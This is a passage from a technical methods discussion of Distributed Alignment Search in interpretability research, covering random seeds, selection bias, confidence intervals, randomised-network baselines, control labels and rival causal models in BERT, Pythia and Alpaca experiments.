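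Some sites can serve as controls within the sweep. Wu and colleagues searched seven of Alpaca's 32 layers at every token from the first digit of the price onwards, and also trained on the token just before that digit. Alpaca processes text from left to right, so its state at that earlier token cannot reflect the price, which comes later. Any score above the trivial baseline there must come from something other than the hypothesised comparison.

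### Random seeds

Each DAS search starts from a random rotation, and different starts can lead to different subspaces. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* (2026) replicated the MoNLI experiment at layer 9 and rank 256 with three seeds, which gave IIAs of 0.892, 0.872 and 0.952. Their mean is 0.905, compared with 1.00 originally reported for this setting. The paper used the best of the three, 0.952, as its baseline for later tests on randomised networks.

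If the replication used a test set of 1,920 pairs, as the original experiment did, sampling error would account for a spread of only about 0.007. The seeds therefore probably led to subspaces of different quality. BERT's own accuracy also varied slightly, between 0.999 and 1.000, so the seed may have affected the fine-tuned network or the data as well as the rotation. In their equality experiment, Geiger and colleagues kept the same network and varied only the seed for the rotation. Varying the network too shows whether the result holds for other networks trained in the same way, which is often more useful to know.

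Wu and colleagues defend reporting the best seed. They argue that the best solution to the training problem corresponds to the best attainable alignment, and that gradient descent may get stuck before reaching it. On this view, a failed run is better evidence about the optimiser than about the network. This is a good reason to keep the seed with the lowest training loss, but not the one with the highest test score, because choosing by test score also favours seeds that scored well by chance.

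It helps to check whether a weak run is stuck or only needs more training. Tanyel and Ayvaz did three runs on a sentiment task in the 160-million-parameter Pythia. After one pass through the data, the runs reached 1.47, 1.38 and 0.15 times the effect of replacing the input. After ten passes, the average was 2.10, the largest effect they could find for any direction, so the third run had only needed more training.

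Comparing the subspaces themselves is also worthwhile, since two seeds can reach the same IIA by different routes. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ hold the k directions found by two runs, their overlap is

$$\frac{1}{k}\,\lVert P_1^{\top}P_2\rVert_F^2,$$

the average share of each direction in one subspace that lies inside the other. It is 1 for identical subspaces and k/D on average for random ones. An overlap of one third would be unremarkable at rank 256 in BERT, but striking at rank 1. In the last state before the output, Tanyel and Ayvaz's rank-1 runs agreed closely, with a median cosine of 0.979 after one pass and 0.995 after ten.

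### What selection adds to a score

Suppose every candidate subspace has a true IIA of 0.80 and the experimenter tests each on 200 independent pairs. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/200}$, or 0.028, so the best score grows with the number of candidates.

| Candidates | Number of scores | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 1 | 0.80 |
| Three seeds | 3 | 0.82 |
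| Three seeds at seven layers | 21 | 0.85 |
| Three seeds at seven layers and ten positions | 210 | 0.87 |

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent. Testing every candidate on the same pairs usually makes their errors correlated, which reduces the inflation, and a larger test set reduces it further.

When seeds really differ, the best one scores above the average, and adding test pairs doesn't change this. With a standard deviation of 0.042, as in the MoNLI replication, the best of three normally distributed scores is on average 0.035 above the mean, and the best of ten is 0.064 above it. The best subspace may really be that good, but someone who runs the search once should expect a lower score. Picking the best seed also makes comparisons unfair if one method has more attempts than another. Whole-state patching, for example, involves no training, so it has no seeds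 to choose from.

Sutter and colleagues plot both the maximum and the mean over ten runs, with a 95% interval around the mean, so readers can see whether a perfect score was typical or unusual.

Experimenters usually use a separate validation set to choose layers and positions. They train all candidates on one group of inputs, choose the rank, site and seed on a second, and score the winner once on a third, the test set. Selection tends to inflate the winner's validation score, but not its test score, because the test pairs were not used to choose it. If several ranks do about equally well on the validation pairs, the smallest is the natural choice because it gives the most specific hypothesis about the network.

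Averaging over layers, as CausalGym does, avoids choosing a single layer, but each layer's contribution is still a maximum over positions on the test pairs. The resulting bias can be small. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with copying whole states, sometimes at two positions together, and chose the second position once on training pairs and once on test pairs. Choosing on test pairs could only raise the score of whole-state copying, but it reduced the number of sites where DAS had the significantly larger effect only from 15,998 to 15,954, out of 18,221. If an experimenter has to select on test pairs, it is safer to do so for the comparison method, as Tanyel and Ayvaz did.

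### Confidence intervals for IIA

For N independent pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$\mathrm{IIA} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{IIA}\,(1-\mathrm{IIA})}{N}}.$$

For an IIA of 0.90 on 100 pairs, this gives a margin of 0.06. But CausalGym's 100 test examples for each task are 50 pairs and the same 50 pairs with base and source swapped. Both versions of a pair contain the same two sentences, so their results may be related. If both versions always succeed or fail together, there are only 50 independent observations, and the margin grows to 0.08.

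The interval for independent pairs can also be too wide. This happens when a swap works in one direction and fails in the other, and the average then hides the failure. On one sentiment task, a DAS direction that Tanyel and Ayvaz examined in a small Qwen model had only 0.03 times the effect of replacing the input when the source review was positive. The average over all pairs and three seeds was 0.86.

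Resampling handles both cases without a formula for the correlation. The experimenter groups each pair with its mirror, draws 50 groups at random with replacement, and computes IIA on the result. The experimenter repeats this a few thousand times (Tanyel and Ayvaz use 2,000) and takes the middle 95% of the values as the interval. Where pairs share sentences in other ways, the groups should be larger. In six of Tanyel and Ayvaz's sentiment templates, all the test pairs came from 10 to 21 sentences, so a hundred pairs contained far less information than a hundred independent pairs would.

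Resampling fails when the measured IIA is 1.00, because every resample is also perfect and the interval has no width. An exact calculation is better in that case. If all 50 groups succeed, a true IIA as low as about 0.94 is still compatible with the result at the 95% level.

These intervals treat the subspace as fixed, so they leave out the variation between seeds, which is hard to estimate well from only three runs. The three MoNLI scores give a 95% interval of 0.905 ± 0.103 for the mean, which extends past 1. Ten runs with the same spread would narrow the interval to ± 0.030.

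A confidence interval for the best of several layers must also account for how that layer was chosen. A simple correction for 24 layers widens each interval from 1.96 to about 3.1 standard errors on either side. This is too cautious when neighbouring layers give similar results, so Tanyel and Ayvaz resample all layers together and build a band wide enough to cover the largest deviation in any of them. They applied this method to a sentiment direction from Tigges and colleagues (2024), who had reported an effect of 109.8% at the best of 24 layers in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. On this scale, replacing the whole input counts as 100%. The re-run gave 114.7%, with a band from 85.0% to 137.4%, so it does not establish that the direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole input.

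## Running the search on untrained and randomised networks

Even with a narrow confidence interval, a high DAS score can come from the search rather than from an algorithm the network has learned. The most direct check is to run the same search on a network with random weights. Such a network can only guess at the task, so it implements no algorithm for it. If DAS still scores higher than a trivial strategy would, the difference comes from the search.

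Experimenters can remove what a network has learned in several ways. Replacing the weights with fresh random ones removes all of it. Using an early checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved near the start of training, removes most of it, but this is a weaker control because a network that still answers at chance may already compute the variable and fail only at the last step. Experimenters can also randomise a trained network's layers one at a time from the top, so that the lower layers still supply the variable but the randomised layers have not learned to use it.

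Choosing a random subspace in a trained network is a different control. Wu and colleagues found that IIA at one site in Alpaca fell from 0.83 to 0.53 with a random rotation. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, Arora and colleagues found that random directions moved the log odds by 0.03 on average, compared with 10.74 for DAS. These comparisons show that training the subspace matters, but not whether the same training would have worked in a network without the variable.

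### How DAS can steer a random network

A random network's hidden states retain information about the input, and changing those states along some directions changes the network's output. DAS can exploit both properties.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights, the type of network behind most language models, almost surely gives different inputs different hidden states at every layer. If all the weights except one are fixed, two given inputs can have the same hidden states only if the remaining weight takes one exact value, which has probability zero. There are only countably many pairs of inputs, so the probability that any pair has the same states is also zero. The proof treats weights as exact real numbers and covers the states of all tokens in a layer together. Most DAS experiments intervene on a single token, for which the same property is a conjecture. The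 proof also doesn't rule out different inputs having very similar states.

To see how a swap can exploit this information, suppose that changing the variable always shifts the state by the same vector δ, and let g be the gradient of the log odds with respect to the state. For small shifts, a swap along a unit direction a changes the log odds by about $(g\cdot a)(a\cdot\delta)$. The best direction lies halfway between g and δ, and its effect is

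$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert + g\cdot\delta\right).$$

In a random network, g and δ are unrelated. The cosine of the angle between two unrelated vectors in 768 dimensions is typically about 0.04, so replacing the whole state changes the log odds by only about 0.04 times $\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$. Intervening along the best single direction changes them by about half of $\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$. Exchanging base and source reverses the sign of δ and therefore of the effect, so intervening along one direction can push the output either way.

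The shift is constant in some tasks. When two sentences differ only in starting with "No" or "The", the difference between the two word vectors is the same in every sentence, even if both vectors are random. The shift from singular to plural varies between nouns, because the vectors for "author" and "authors" are unrelated in a random network. With a short list of nouns, some direction will still separate all the singulars from the plurals, but it won't generalise to new nouns. This fits Sutter and colleagues' finding that their maps failed on a random language model when the test names were new.

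Standard DAS is also limited in ways that make it less likely to succeed on a random network. A linear swap can never move the state further than the distance between the base and source states, so it has little effect in a random network whose states barely differ. Success also depends on the task. If only a weighted sum follows the site, the log odds after a swap are the sum of one term from the base and one from the source. That is enough when the target is always the source's answer, as in CausalGym.

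It is not enough for hierarchical equality. There are four possible swaps between two base inputs, one with an equal right-hand pair and one without, and two source inputs, one with an equal left-hand pair and one without. Two of the swaps should give True and two False. But the log odds of the two True cases have the same sum as those of the two False cases, so at least one of the four must have the wrong sign. If all four combinations are equally common, no subspace of any rank can exceed 0.75 accuracy at such a site. Non-linear layers after the site can lift this limit, though random ones would do so only by luck.

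### Standard DAS on random weights

Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on frozen random networks that scored 50% on hierarchical equality. They kept the input at 16 numbers and widened the hidden layers, expecting more neurons to give DAS more random structure to search. In small networks, IIA stayed at chance. According to *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search*, it rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input, reaching 0.64 at 4,096 units (256 times the input size).

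A wide random layer computes thousands of different functions of the same 16 numbers. A weighted sum of enough of these functions can approximate almost any function of the input, including whether w equals x. Widening the layer also gives the search more parameters. At 4,096 units, a subspace that takes up half the layer has 4.2 million free parameters, more than six times the number of training pairs in the main equality experiment. If the score is measured on training pairs, some of the rise could therefore be memorisation.

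Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS "cannot construct entirely new behaviors from random structure". Their results on small networks support this, and the main experiment used layers of only 16 or 32 units, so its perfect score is probably not an artefact of the search. The wide networks support the conclusion less well, because DAS scored 0.64 on them, which is far below 1.00 but clearly above 0.50. This matters for large language models, whose hidden states normally have thousands of dimensions.

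Wu and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, the model underlying Alpaca, random weights and ran Boundless DAS on its first layer with the price task. The random model's accuracy was close to 0% because it could output any word in its vocabulary and almost never produced "yes" or "no". After the search, IIA ranged from 0% to 69% depending on the token. Always giving the most common label would have scored 66%.

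Wu and colleagues found that swapping the subspaces that scored near that level made "yes" or "no" likely but did not distinguish between them. IIA can therefore rise from zero to about two thirds even when the variable is absent. If a paper reported only the random model's original accuracy as the baseline, the search would seem to have found a great deal.

The same subspaces scored 0% on all the paper's robustness checks, which changed the price range, added irrelevant text or asked for different answer words. They also scored 0% on a second random network. The last result is less informative than it seems, because a subspace found in one trained network would not normally work in a separately trained one either. The comparison also covers only the first layer, while some of the highest scores in Alpaca came from around layer 10.

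CausalGym (Arora et al.) repeated its DAS experiments on checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, for two grammatical tasks. DAS had an effect at every checkpoint, including the newly initialised model. This is less surprising than it would be with IIA, because CausalGym measures the effect with a log odds ratio, which counts any shift towards the source's answer, however small.

The location of the effects was more informative than their presence. On the task with "any", the main verb mattered by training step 1,000, the auxiliary verb by step 2,000 and the word "that" by step 3,000. Linear probes gave smaller effects but largely identified the same important positions. A pattern across sites that develops as the model learns is better evidence of a learned mechanism than a large effect at one site, which may have existed before training.

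### Non-linear maps on random weights

Each layer of Sutter and colleagues' reversible network adds a learned function of one part of the state to the rest, so the layer can be undone exactly. Unlike with a rotation, the state produced by mixing the base and the source can then be far from both.

The score above 0.80 on a random equality network was the best of five runs, using the most complex map tested, at the first layer, with eight coordinates for each equality. Scores for simpler maps rose only gradually as the network trained. Random networks also often scored above 0.80 on the distributive-law task.

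The indirect object identification experiments used interventions at the middle layer of Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models ever learn the task, but the non-linear map scored perfectly on all four when their weights were random. After training, it scored lower on the two smaller models, possibly because their states had become concentrated in a few directions and were harder for the map to tell apart. Since an untrained network can score higher than a trained one, it would be a mistake to treat the random score as the search's contribution and subtract it from the trained score.

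The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers aligned almost perfectly with the model at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. A four-layer map mostly did the same, but its score dipped at step 1,000, when the model may have been relying on word frequencies and ignoring context. Maps with one or two layers aligned perfectly only later in training. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

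Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour the linear map, but that they can't justify the preference formally. We would expect this pattern if the model learned to represent the order of the names along a few directions. But a less flexible map would probably lag behind a more flexible one anyway, so the match with the model's learning is only suggestive.

Their training records suggest that stopping the search too early can make this check falsely reassuring. On the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss was flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of about 7,800, then dropped suddenly. If they had stopped after the first of the two passes through the data, at about 3,900 steps, the map would probably have failed. Even the non-linear map failed on one of five retrained copies of the 410-million-parameter model, although that copy had learned the task. They attribute this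 to poor training of the map. A low score on a random network is convincing only if the experimenter has also tried more steps and other learning rates.

### Why an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues also prove a theorem about maps with no limit on their complexity. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that meets five assumptions, there is an invertible map for each layer under which every swap changes the network's output exactly as the algorithm predicts. The swapped values must be ones that actual inputs can produce. The assumptions are:

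1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs have different hidden states in every layer.
3. From every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output, without a tie.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The proof relies on a layer having uncountably many possible states, of which the inputs produce only countably many. The map first recodes the states that occur in normal runs so that each coordinate identifies the entire state. Swapping a coordinate then creates a combination of coordinates that never occurs in a normal run. The swapped coordinate identifies the source and the others identify the base, so the combination determines the counterfactual label.

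The map can therefore send each combination back to some unused hidden state from which the network gives that label. Small changes to a state do not alter the output, so uncountably many states are suitable and the map never has to use one twice. The construction proceeds layer by layer. The map acts as an enormous lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers, and the network only has to read them out.

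The fifth assumption means that the theorem as stated does not cover random networks. The theorem needs this assumption because the network must also match the algorithm on runs without an intervention, where the map cannot change the answer. But a swap between two different inputs always creates a new combination, which the map can send anywhere. The same construction would therefore make a random network give the right answer on every such swap, if the network met the other assumptions. This helps explain how a network that cannot do the task can reach an IIA of 1.00.

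The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training will find it. Sutter and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the trained equality network stores the identity of the first object. The non-linear map's IIA on its training set did not exceed 0.55 with 1.28 million examples, but passed 0.99 with only 1,000. A lookup table of limited size would show the same pattern, because it could memorise the small set but not the large one. However, the maps that worked on random networks generalised to held-out inputs, so memorisation can't fully explain their success.

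None of this applies to a rotation, because a rotation cannot send mixed states to arbitrary places. The theorem is a reason to restrict the map, but experiments are needed to determine how reliable standard DAS is.

### The floor in the BERT replication

*Sanity Checks* ran DAS on a BERT with fresh random weights, using the MoNLI task. The original paper did not include this test. IIA on the random network was 0.360 at rank 64, 0.385 at rank 128 and 0.393 at rank 256, while the best seed on the trained network reached 0.952 at rank 256. The post takes 0.50 as chance and describes the random network's scores as well below it.

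Scores that far below chance are odd. On 1,920 balanced pairs, guessing would usually score within about 0.02 of 0.50. A subspace with an IIA of 0.36 would also be useful, since reversing every answer would give 0.64. It is hard to see why a search designed to raise the score would end with such a low one.

A constant answer is the likeliest explanation. If IIA is the share of swaps that give the right label, as the post defines it, a constant answer scores 0.50 on balanced labels. But another common measure, macro-F1, gives a different result. The F1 of a label combines its precision (how often the label is right when the network uses it) with its recall (how many of the cases it should cover it does cover), and macro-F1 averages this over the labels. For a network that always answers "entails":

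$$F_1(\text{entails}) = \frac{2\times 0.5\times 1}{0.5+1} = 0.667,\qquad F_1(\text{neutral}) = 0,\qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = 0.333.$$

The post reports task performance as F1, which is exactly 0.333 for every network with at least the last layer randomised. A constant answer gets that macro-F1 score when two labels are balanced. The lowest IIA values cluster around the same number, so the reported IIA is probably macro-F1 too. If IIA were plain accuracy, a constant answer could still score 0.33 on unbalanced labels, but then the search could have reached 0.67 by always producing the more common label. It did not reach 0.67 even in the post's test with shuffled labels, where it scored 0.507.

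If this reading is right, a network that ignores its input scores between 0.333, if it always gives the same answer, and 0.50, if it gives both answers equally often. A network that gave one answer on a random 8% of pairs and the other answer on the rest would score 0.393, with exactly half of its answers correct. All three random scores are then consistent with a search that found nothing, so they are at the floor rather than below it. The post's main conclusion still holds.

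The result still comes from one random network and a search of about 1,900 steps. The post also argues that BERT is a favourable case because the subspace covers only 256 of 768 dimensions. But the ratio that mattered in the equality experiment was hidden-layer width to input size, which isn't comparable to the share of dimensions the subspace covers. A better reason to expect a low score is that the special first token is the same in every sentence. In a random BERT its state probably varies little between inputs, so a linear swap has little to transfer.

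### Randomising one layer at a time

*Sanity Checks* also randomised the trained BERT from the top down, a procedure that Adebayo and colleagues used in 2018 to test methods for explaining image classifiers. The intervention stayed at layer 9.

| Randomised parts | Task F1 | IIA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.952 |
| Classifier | 0.760 | 0.947 |
| Classifier and layer 11 | 0.333 | 0.682 |
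| Down to layer 10 | 0.333 | 0.699 |
| Down to layer 9 | 0.333 | 0.551 |
| Down to layer 8 | 0.333 | 0.517 |
| Down to layer 7 | 0.333 | 0.350 |
| Down to layer 6 or further | 0.333 | 0.328 to 0.416 |

When only the classifier was randomised, the swaps gave the right answer far more often than the network itself did. This suggests that a new subspace was trained for each row and that it compensated for the random classifier. The post infers that the causal structure lies in the representations and not in the final readout. This is reasonable for layer 9, which was not randomised. But IIA hardly changed when the network stopped carrying out the algorithm reliably.

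The row for layer 10 is the most informative. Layers 0 to 9 are intact, so the site holds exactly what it held in the trained network. Everything after the site is random, and the network gives the same answer to every input. No later layer has learned to use the variables, yet the score is 0.699, well above the 0.50 that guessing could reach. The swap must be changing the state in a direction that happens to affect the output of the random layers. This is the dormant pathway that Makelov and colleagues described, or something very close to it.

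A score of 0.70 is therefore a more appropriate baseline than the 0.39 of a fully random BERT for the claim that later layers use the variable. The trained network scores about 0.25 above the 0.70 baseline. A paper that compared its score only with a fully random network would overstate the margin.

The post describes the decline as monotonic, but the score rises slightly at layer 10 and again further down. These rises are small compared with the range of 0.08 between seeds on the trained network. The values of 0.551 and 0.517 are too close to 0.50 to interpret without repeated runs. Randomising only the layers below the site would also be useful, because it would show how far DAS can steer trained upper layers when the state they receive contains nothing learned.

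### What a passed test shows for a linear map

Suppose standard DAS scores close to 1.00 on a trained network but stays at the floor on random ones. The comparison is fair if the architecture, site, rank and pairs are the same, and the experimenter tries the same number of seeds and selects among them in the same way. Using several random networks takes little extra compute, since the networks themselves need no training. The result shows that the high score depends on weights the network learned, and that the number of available directions is not enough to produce it. Flexible non-linear maps fail this test because they also score highly on random networks.

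It leaves two other explanations open. Training may make a network easier to steer in general, by making the differences between its states more consistent and its output more responsive to them. Results from a random network would then underestimate what the search can achieve without the hypothesised mechanism, as the layer-10 result suggests.

The subspace may also hold a different learned variable. Training creates many features that are related to the hypothesised one and affect the output, and a random network has none of them. For example, the MoNLI subspace held the identities of two words instead of the relation between them. BERT would have to learn to represent either in a usable form, so a low score on random weights is equally compatible with both.

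## Control labels and rival variables

Experimenters can also keep the trained network and change the labels instead of randomising the weights. Arbitrary labels test whether the search can produce effects that nothing in the network's training would have encouraged. Labels from another plausible algorithm test whether the search can distinguish the hypothesised variable from a competitor, and a search can pass either test while failing the other.

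### Control tasks for probes

Control labels come from research on probes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a part-of-speech probe extracts the tags from the hidden state or learns them from its training examples. Their control task gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random, and the word kept that tag in every sentence. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequency. A probe can get these tags right only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, which works only for words that occurred in training.

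Selectivity is the score on the real task minus the score on the control task. On hidden states from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. This larger probe could memorise most of the vocabulary, so its slightly higher accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Reducing the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6, and the probe still scored 97.2% on real tags.

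Later researchers questioned what these scores measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it one tag everywhere, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. Its own prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on random tags. Hidden states encode word identity, so the network supplies part of the information the control task needs. Control tasks are nonetheless still a standard check on probes, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, presents them as the baseline.

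### "Dog" and "give" in CausalGym

Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions in CausalGym, which has 29 tasks, 28 of them from SyntaxGym, an earlier collection of grammatical tests. The tasks cover agreement, words that need a particular context (such as "any" after a negation), sentences that mislead the reader at first, subordinate clauses, and dependencies between distant words. Each task contrasts two kinds of sentence with different expected next words. In the gender task, for example, the expected next word is "he" after "John walked because" and "she" after "Jane walked because".

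The control replaces the two answers with "dog" for every sentence about a man and "give" for every sentence about a woman. DAS then trains a new direction that should make the network favour "give" when the source is about a woman. There is no reason to expect the network to connect gender with these words.

The overall score is again the log odds ratio at the best region of the sentence in each layer, averaged over layers. For selectivity, Arora and colleagues first subtract the control effect from the real effect at each site, then choose regions and average in the same way. These are the results for the largest model, Pythia-6.9b, averaged over all tasks.

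| Method | Log odds ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between class averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had almost three times the effect of the probe, but lower selectivity. At the regions where DAS worked best on the real tasks, its control effect must have averaged at least 9.95 − 2.48 = 7.47. DAS could therefore shift the choice between two irrelevant words about three quarters as much as the choice between the real answers. DAS was as selective as the probe, or slightly more so, in the three smallest Pythia models, and less selective in the six larger ones.

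The averages hide large differences between tasks. On the gender task, DAS had an effect of 4.18 and a selectivity of 3.15. On a task that contrasts "ever" with "never", the effect was 14.01 but the selectivity was only 0.73. Ranking the two results by raw effect would put the "ever"/"never" task first, although the control almost entirely explains that result.

### How selectivity can exceed the raw score

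The probe's selectivity of 3.79 is higher than its raw score of 3.42. This could not happen in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, because accuracy on a control task cannot fall below zero. Here the effect is measured as a log odds ratio, which can be negative. If a layer's selectivity is higher than its best raw effect, the control effect in the chosen region must be negative, meaning that the swap moved the odds away from the control label.

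Most of the excess comes from two related tasks. One contrasts "What the young man did was", which should continue with a verb such as "make", with "What the young man ate was", which should continue with "for". The probe scored 4.53 on this task but had a selectivity of 10.39. "Give" is a verb, so it fits better after "did" than after "ate". If the control assigned "dog" to the "did" sentences and "give" to the "ate" sentences, a swap from "did" to "ate" would make "give" less likely when the control label required it to become more likely. The control effect would then be negative, and subtracting it would raise the selectivity above the probe's score.

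Without these two tasks, the probe averages 3.35 for the raw effect and 3.31 for selectivity, while DAS has a selectivity of 2.51. The probe's selectivity is still higher than that of DAS, but it no longer exceeds the probe's raw effect. Running the control twice, with the two words swapped the second time, would remove this bias for a probe. The probe's direction does not depend on the output words, so its control effects in the two runs would have opposite signs and cancel.

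### What low selectivity means for DAS

The control affects DAS and probes differently. Renaming the answers doesn't change the probe's training problem, so the probe should find the same direction. DAS trains on the network's output, so it can search for a new direction that suits "dog" and "give".

The small-shift approximation for random networks shows how much this matters. As before, δ is the shift in the state, g is the gradient of the log odds, and the best direction for the real task has an effect of $\tfrac12(\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert + g\cdot\delta)$. Let $g_c$ be the same gradient for the control words. If $g_c$ is unrelated to δ, the best direction for the control has an effect of about $\tfrac12\lVert g_c\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert$. If the two gradients are equally long, the selectivity of DAS is

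$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert g\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert + g\cdot\delta\right) - \tfrac12\lVert g_c\rVert\lVert\delta\rVert = \tfrac12\, g\cdot\delta.$$

The difference between class averages points along δ. Swapping along it has an effect of g·δ on the real task and about zero on the control, so its selectivity is g·δ, twice that of DAS. In Pythia-6.9b the gap was much smaller, 2.85 against 2.48, because real swaps are neither small nor identical across sentences. But the calculation shows that DAS can be less selective even when the network uses the variable and both methods rely on it. The ranking in CausalGym is therefore weak evidence that probes find better directions. The size of the control effect is more informative because it shows how far DAS can move an output unrelated to the variable.

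The control also leaves the variable intact. When the answers are "dog" and "give", the hidden state still encodes gender, and only gender's connection to the output is arbitrary. The control therefore does not test whether DAS could find a meaningless variable. Arora and colleagues note that they could not copy Hewitt and Liang's design exactly, because the labels in CausalGym already depend on particular words.

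The "dog" and "give" labels first appeared in the Boundless DAS paper, where Wu and colleagues used them on a LLaMA-7B model with random weights. They found a subspace that made the two words likely in place of "yes" and "no". They did not report running this control on the trained Alpaca model, so their result can't be used to estimate how much of Alpaca's score of about 0.9 the search could have produced with irrelevant answers.

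### Shuffled and random labels

The BERT replication in *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* seems to contradict CausalGym. The paper reports two controls on the trained network at layer 9 and rank 256. One kept the base and source inputs but shuffled the counterfactual labels among the pairs. The other gave each example two random binary values and computed the labels as if these were the values of negation and of the relation between the words.

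| Labels | IIA | Training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Correct causal model | 0.952 | 77.4 |
| Shuffled | 0.507 | 679.7 |
| Random binary variables | 0.503 | 2372.5 |

The post concludes that the rotation cannot overfit arbitrary counterfactual mappings, while Arora and colleagues conclude that DAS can perform well on arbitrary input-output mappings. Each conclusion fits its own data because the labels are arbitrary in different ways.

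In CausalGym, all the labels follow one rule: the word is "give" whenever the source is about a woman. DAS can learn this rule from a few hundred examples and apply it to new sentences. Shuffled labels follow no rule, so two pairs with the same negation and word relations can have opposite labels, and the search can only memorise them one by one. Hewitt and Liang (2019) made a similar distinction between their own tasks, which gave each word one random label, and earlier tests, which gave every example its own random label.

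| Control | What the search has to learn | Where it can succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the two answers | A link from the real variable to two other words | New inputs |
| One random label per word | A list of words | New sentences with the same words |
| One random label per input | A list of inputs | New pairings of the same inputs |
| Shuffle the labels of the pairs | A list of pairs | The training pairs only |

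On held-out pairs, shuffled labels give an expected accuracy of 0.50 whatever subspace the search finds, because a new pair's label is unrelated to its contents. If the 0.507 comes from held-out pairs, it is therefore not evidence about DAS. The high training loss is better evidence, because it shows that the rotation did not memorise many of the training pairs in five passes through the data, even though it had many more free parameters than there were pairs. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for the 0.952. It doesn't rule out a dormant pathway, because a search can exploit one only if the labels depend on something in the hidden state, and shuffled labels do not.

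*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two kinds of control for probes trained to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patches from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The first control gives all states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising positions. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other pattern. All 50 probes in the paper's main analysis beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another on a scale where chance is 0.5, so they had learned something beyond position. A DAS experiment could use both controls whenever an obvious feature, such as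 sentence length, predicts part of the counterfactual label.

### Rivals in the original experiments

Beating random labels is an easy test for a causal model. *Sanity Checks for Distributed Alignment Search* acknowledges that it tested only obviously wrong models and suggests testing more plausible ones next. A rival causal model gives the right answer on every ordinary input but has different intermediate variables, so only interventions can distinguish it from the favoured hypothesis.

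Geiger and colleagues included such rivals in the first DAS paper. For hierarchical equality, one alternative has a single intermediate variable, "w equals x", and another stores only the identity of w and leaves all comparisons to the end. For MoNLI, the alternatives store only the relation between the two words or the identity of one word. The table shows the best training IIA of three seeds for the equality network with 16 units (layer 1, rank 8) and for BERT (layer 9, rank 256).

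| Variable in the causal model | Hierarchical equality | MoNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Both variables of the main hypothesis | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Left-hand equality, or word relation | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Identity of one object or word | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| The same identity, searched for inside the subspace from the second row | 0.51 | 0.98 |

In the equality network, the identity of w scored no better than chance, between 0.49 and 0.55 at every layer, rank and network size. This is good evidence against that rival variable, at least for linear subspaces, and shows that DAS could not impose just any variable on this network.

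The 0.90 for the left-hand equality is harder to explain. A network that computes both equalities also computes the left one, so the two hypotheses are not really competitors. The search for both scored 1.00 on a mixture of pairs that included swaps of the left equality alone. Its subspace for the left equality would therefore have scored close to 1.00 on the narrower hypothesis too. The separate search for that hypothesis had the same rank and three seeds, but did not find this solution. Poor optimisation alone can evidently lower a rival's score by 0.10, so a modest gap between two causal models should not count against either until more seeds have been run.

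On MoNLI, the rival variable, word identity, came much closer to the word relation's score. It scored between 0.93 and 0.96 at layer 9, depending on the rank. At layer 7, it matched the word relation at rank 64 (both 0.88) and slightly exceeded it at rank 128 (0.89 against 0.88). Reporting only the relation's perfect score would have hidden that word identity did almost as well.

### Searching inside a found subspace

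The last row of the table comes from a second search, which asks whether a subspace contains a smaller part with a meaning of its own. Let the columns of P be the k directions that the first search found for the word relation. Geiger and colleagues freeze P and train a second rotation that acts only within those k dimensions. If the columns of Q are the first k/2 directions of this second rotation, the intervention is

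$$h' = h_b + PQQ^{\top}P^{\top}(h_s - h_b).$$

The swap copies half of the subspace from the source and leaves the rest of the state as it was in the base. The training labels now come from the rival causal model, here the one for word identity. If the subspace held only the relation, swapping half of it should not transfer a word's identity.

The second search scored 0.97 at ranks 64 and 128 and 0.98 at rank 256, so Geiger and colleagues reinterpreted the subspace as a "data structure" that holds the identities of two words. The same procedure scored only 0.50 or 0.51 in the equality network.

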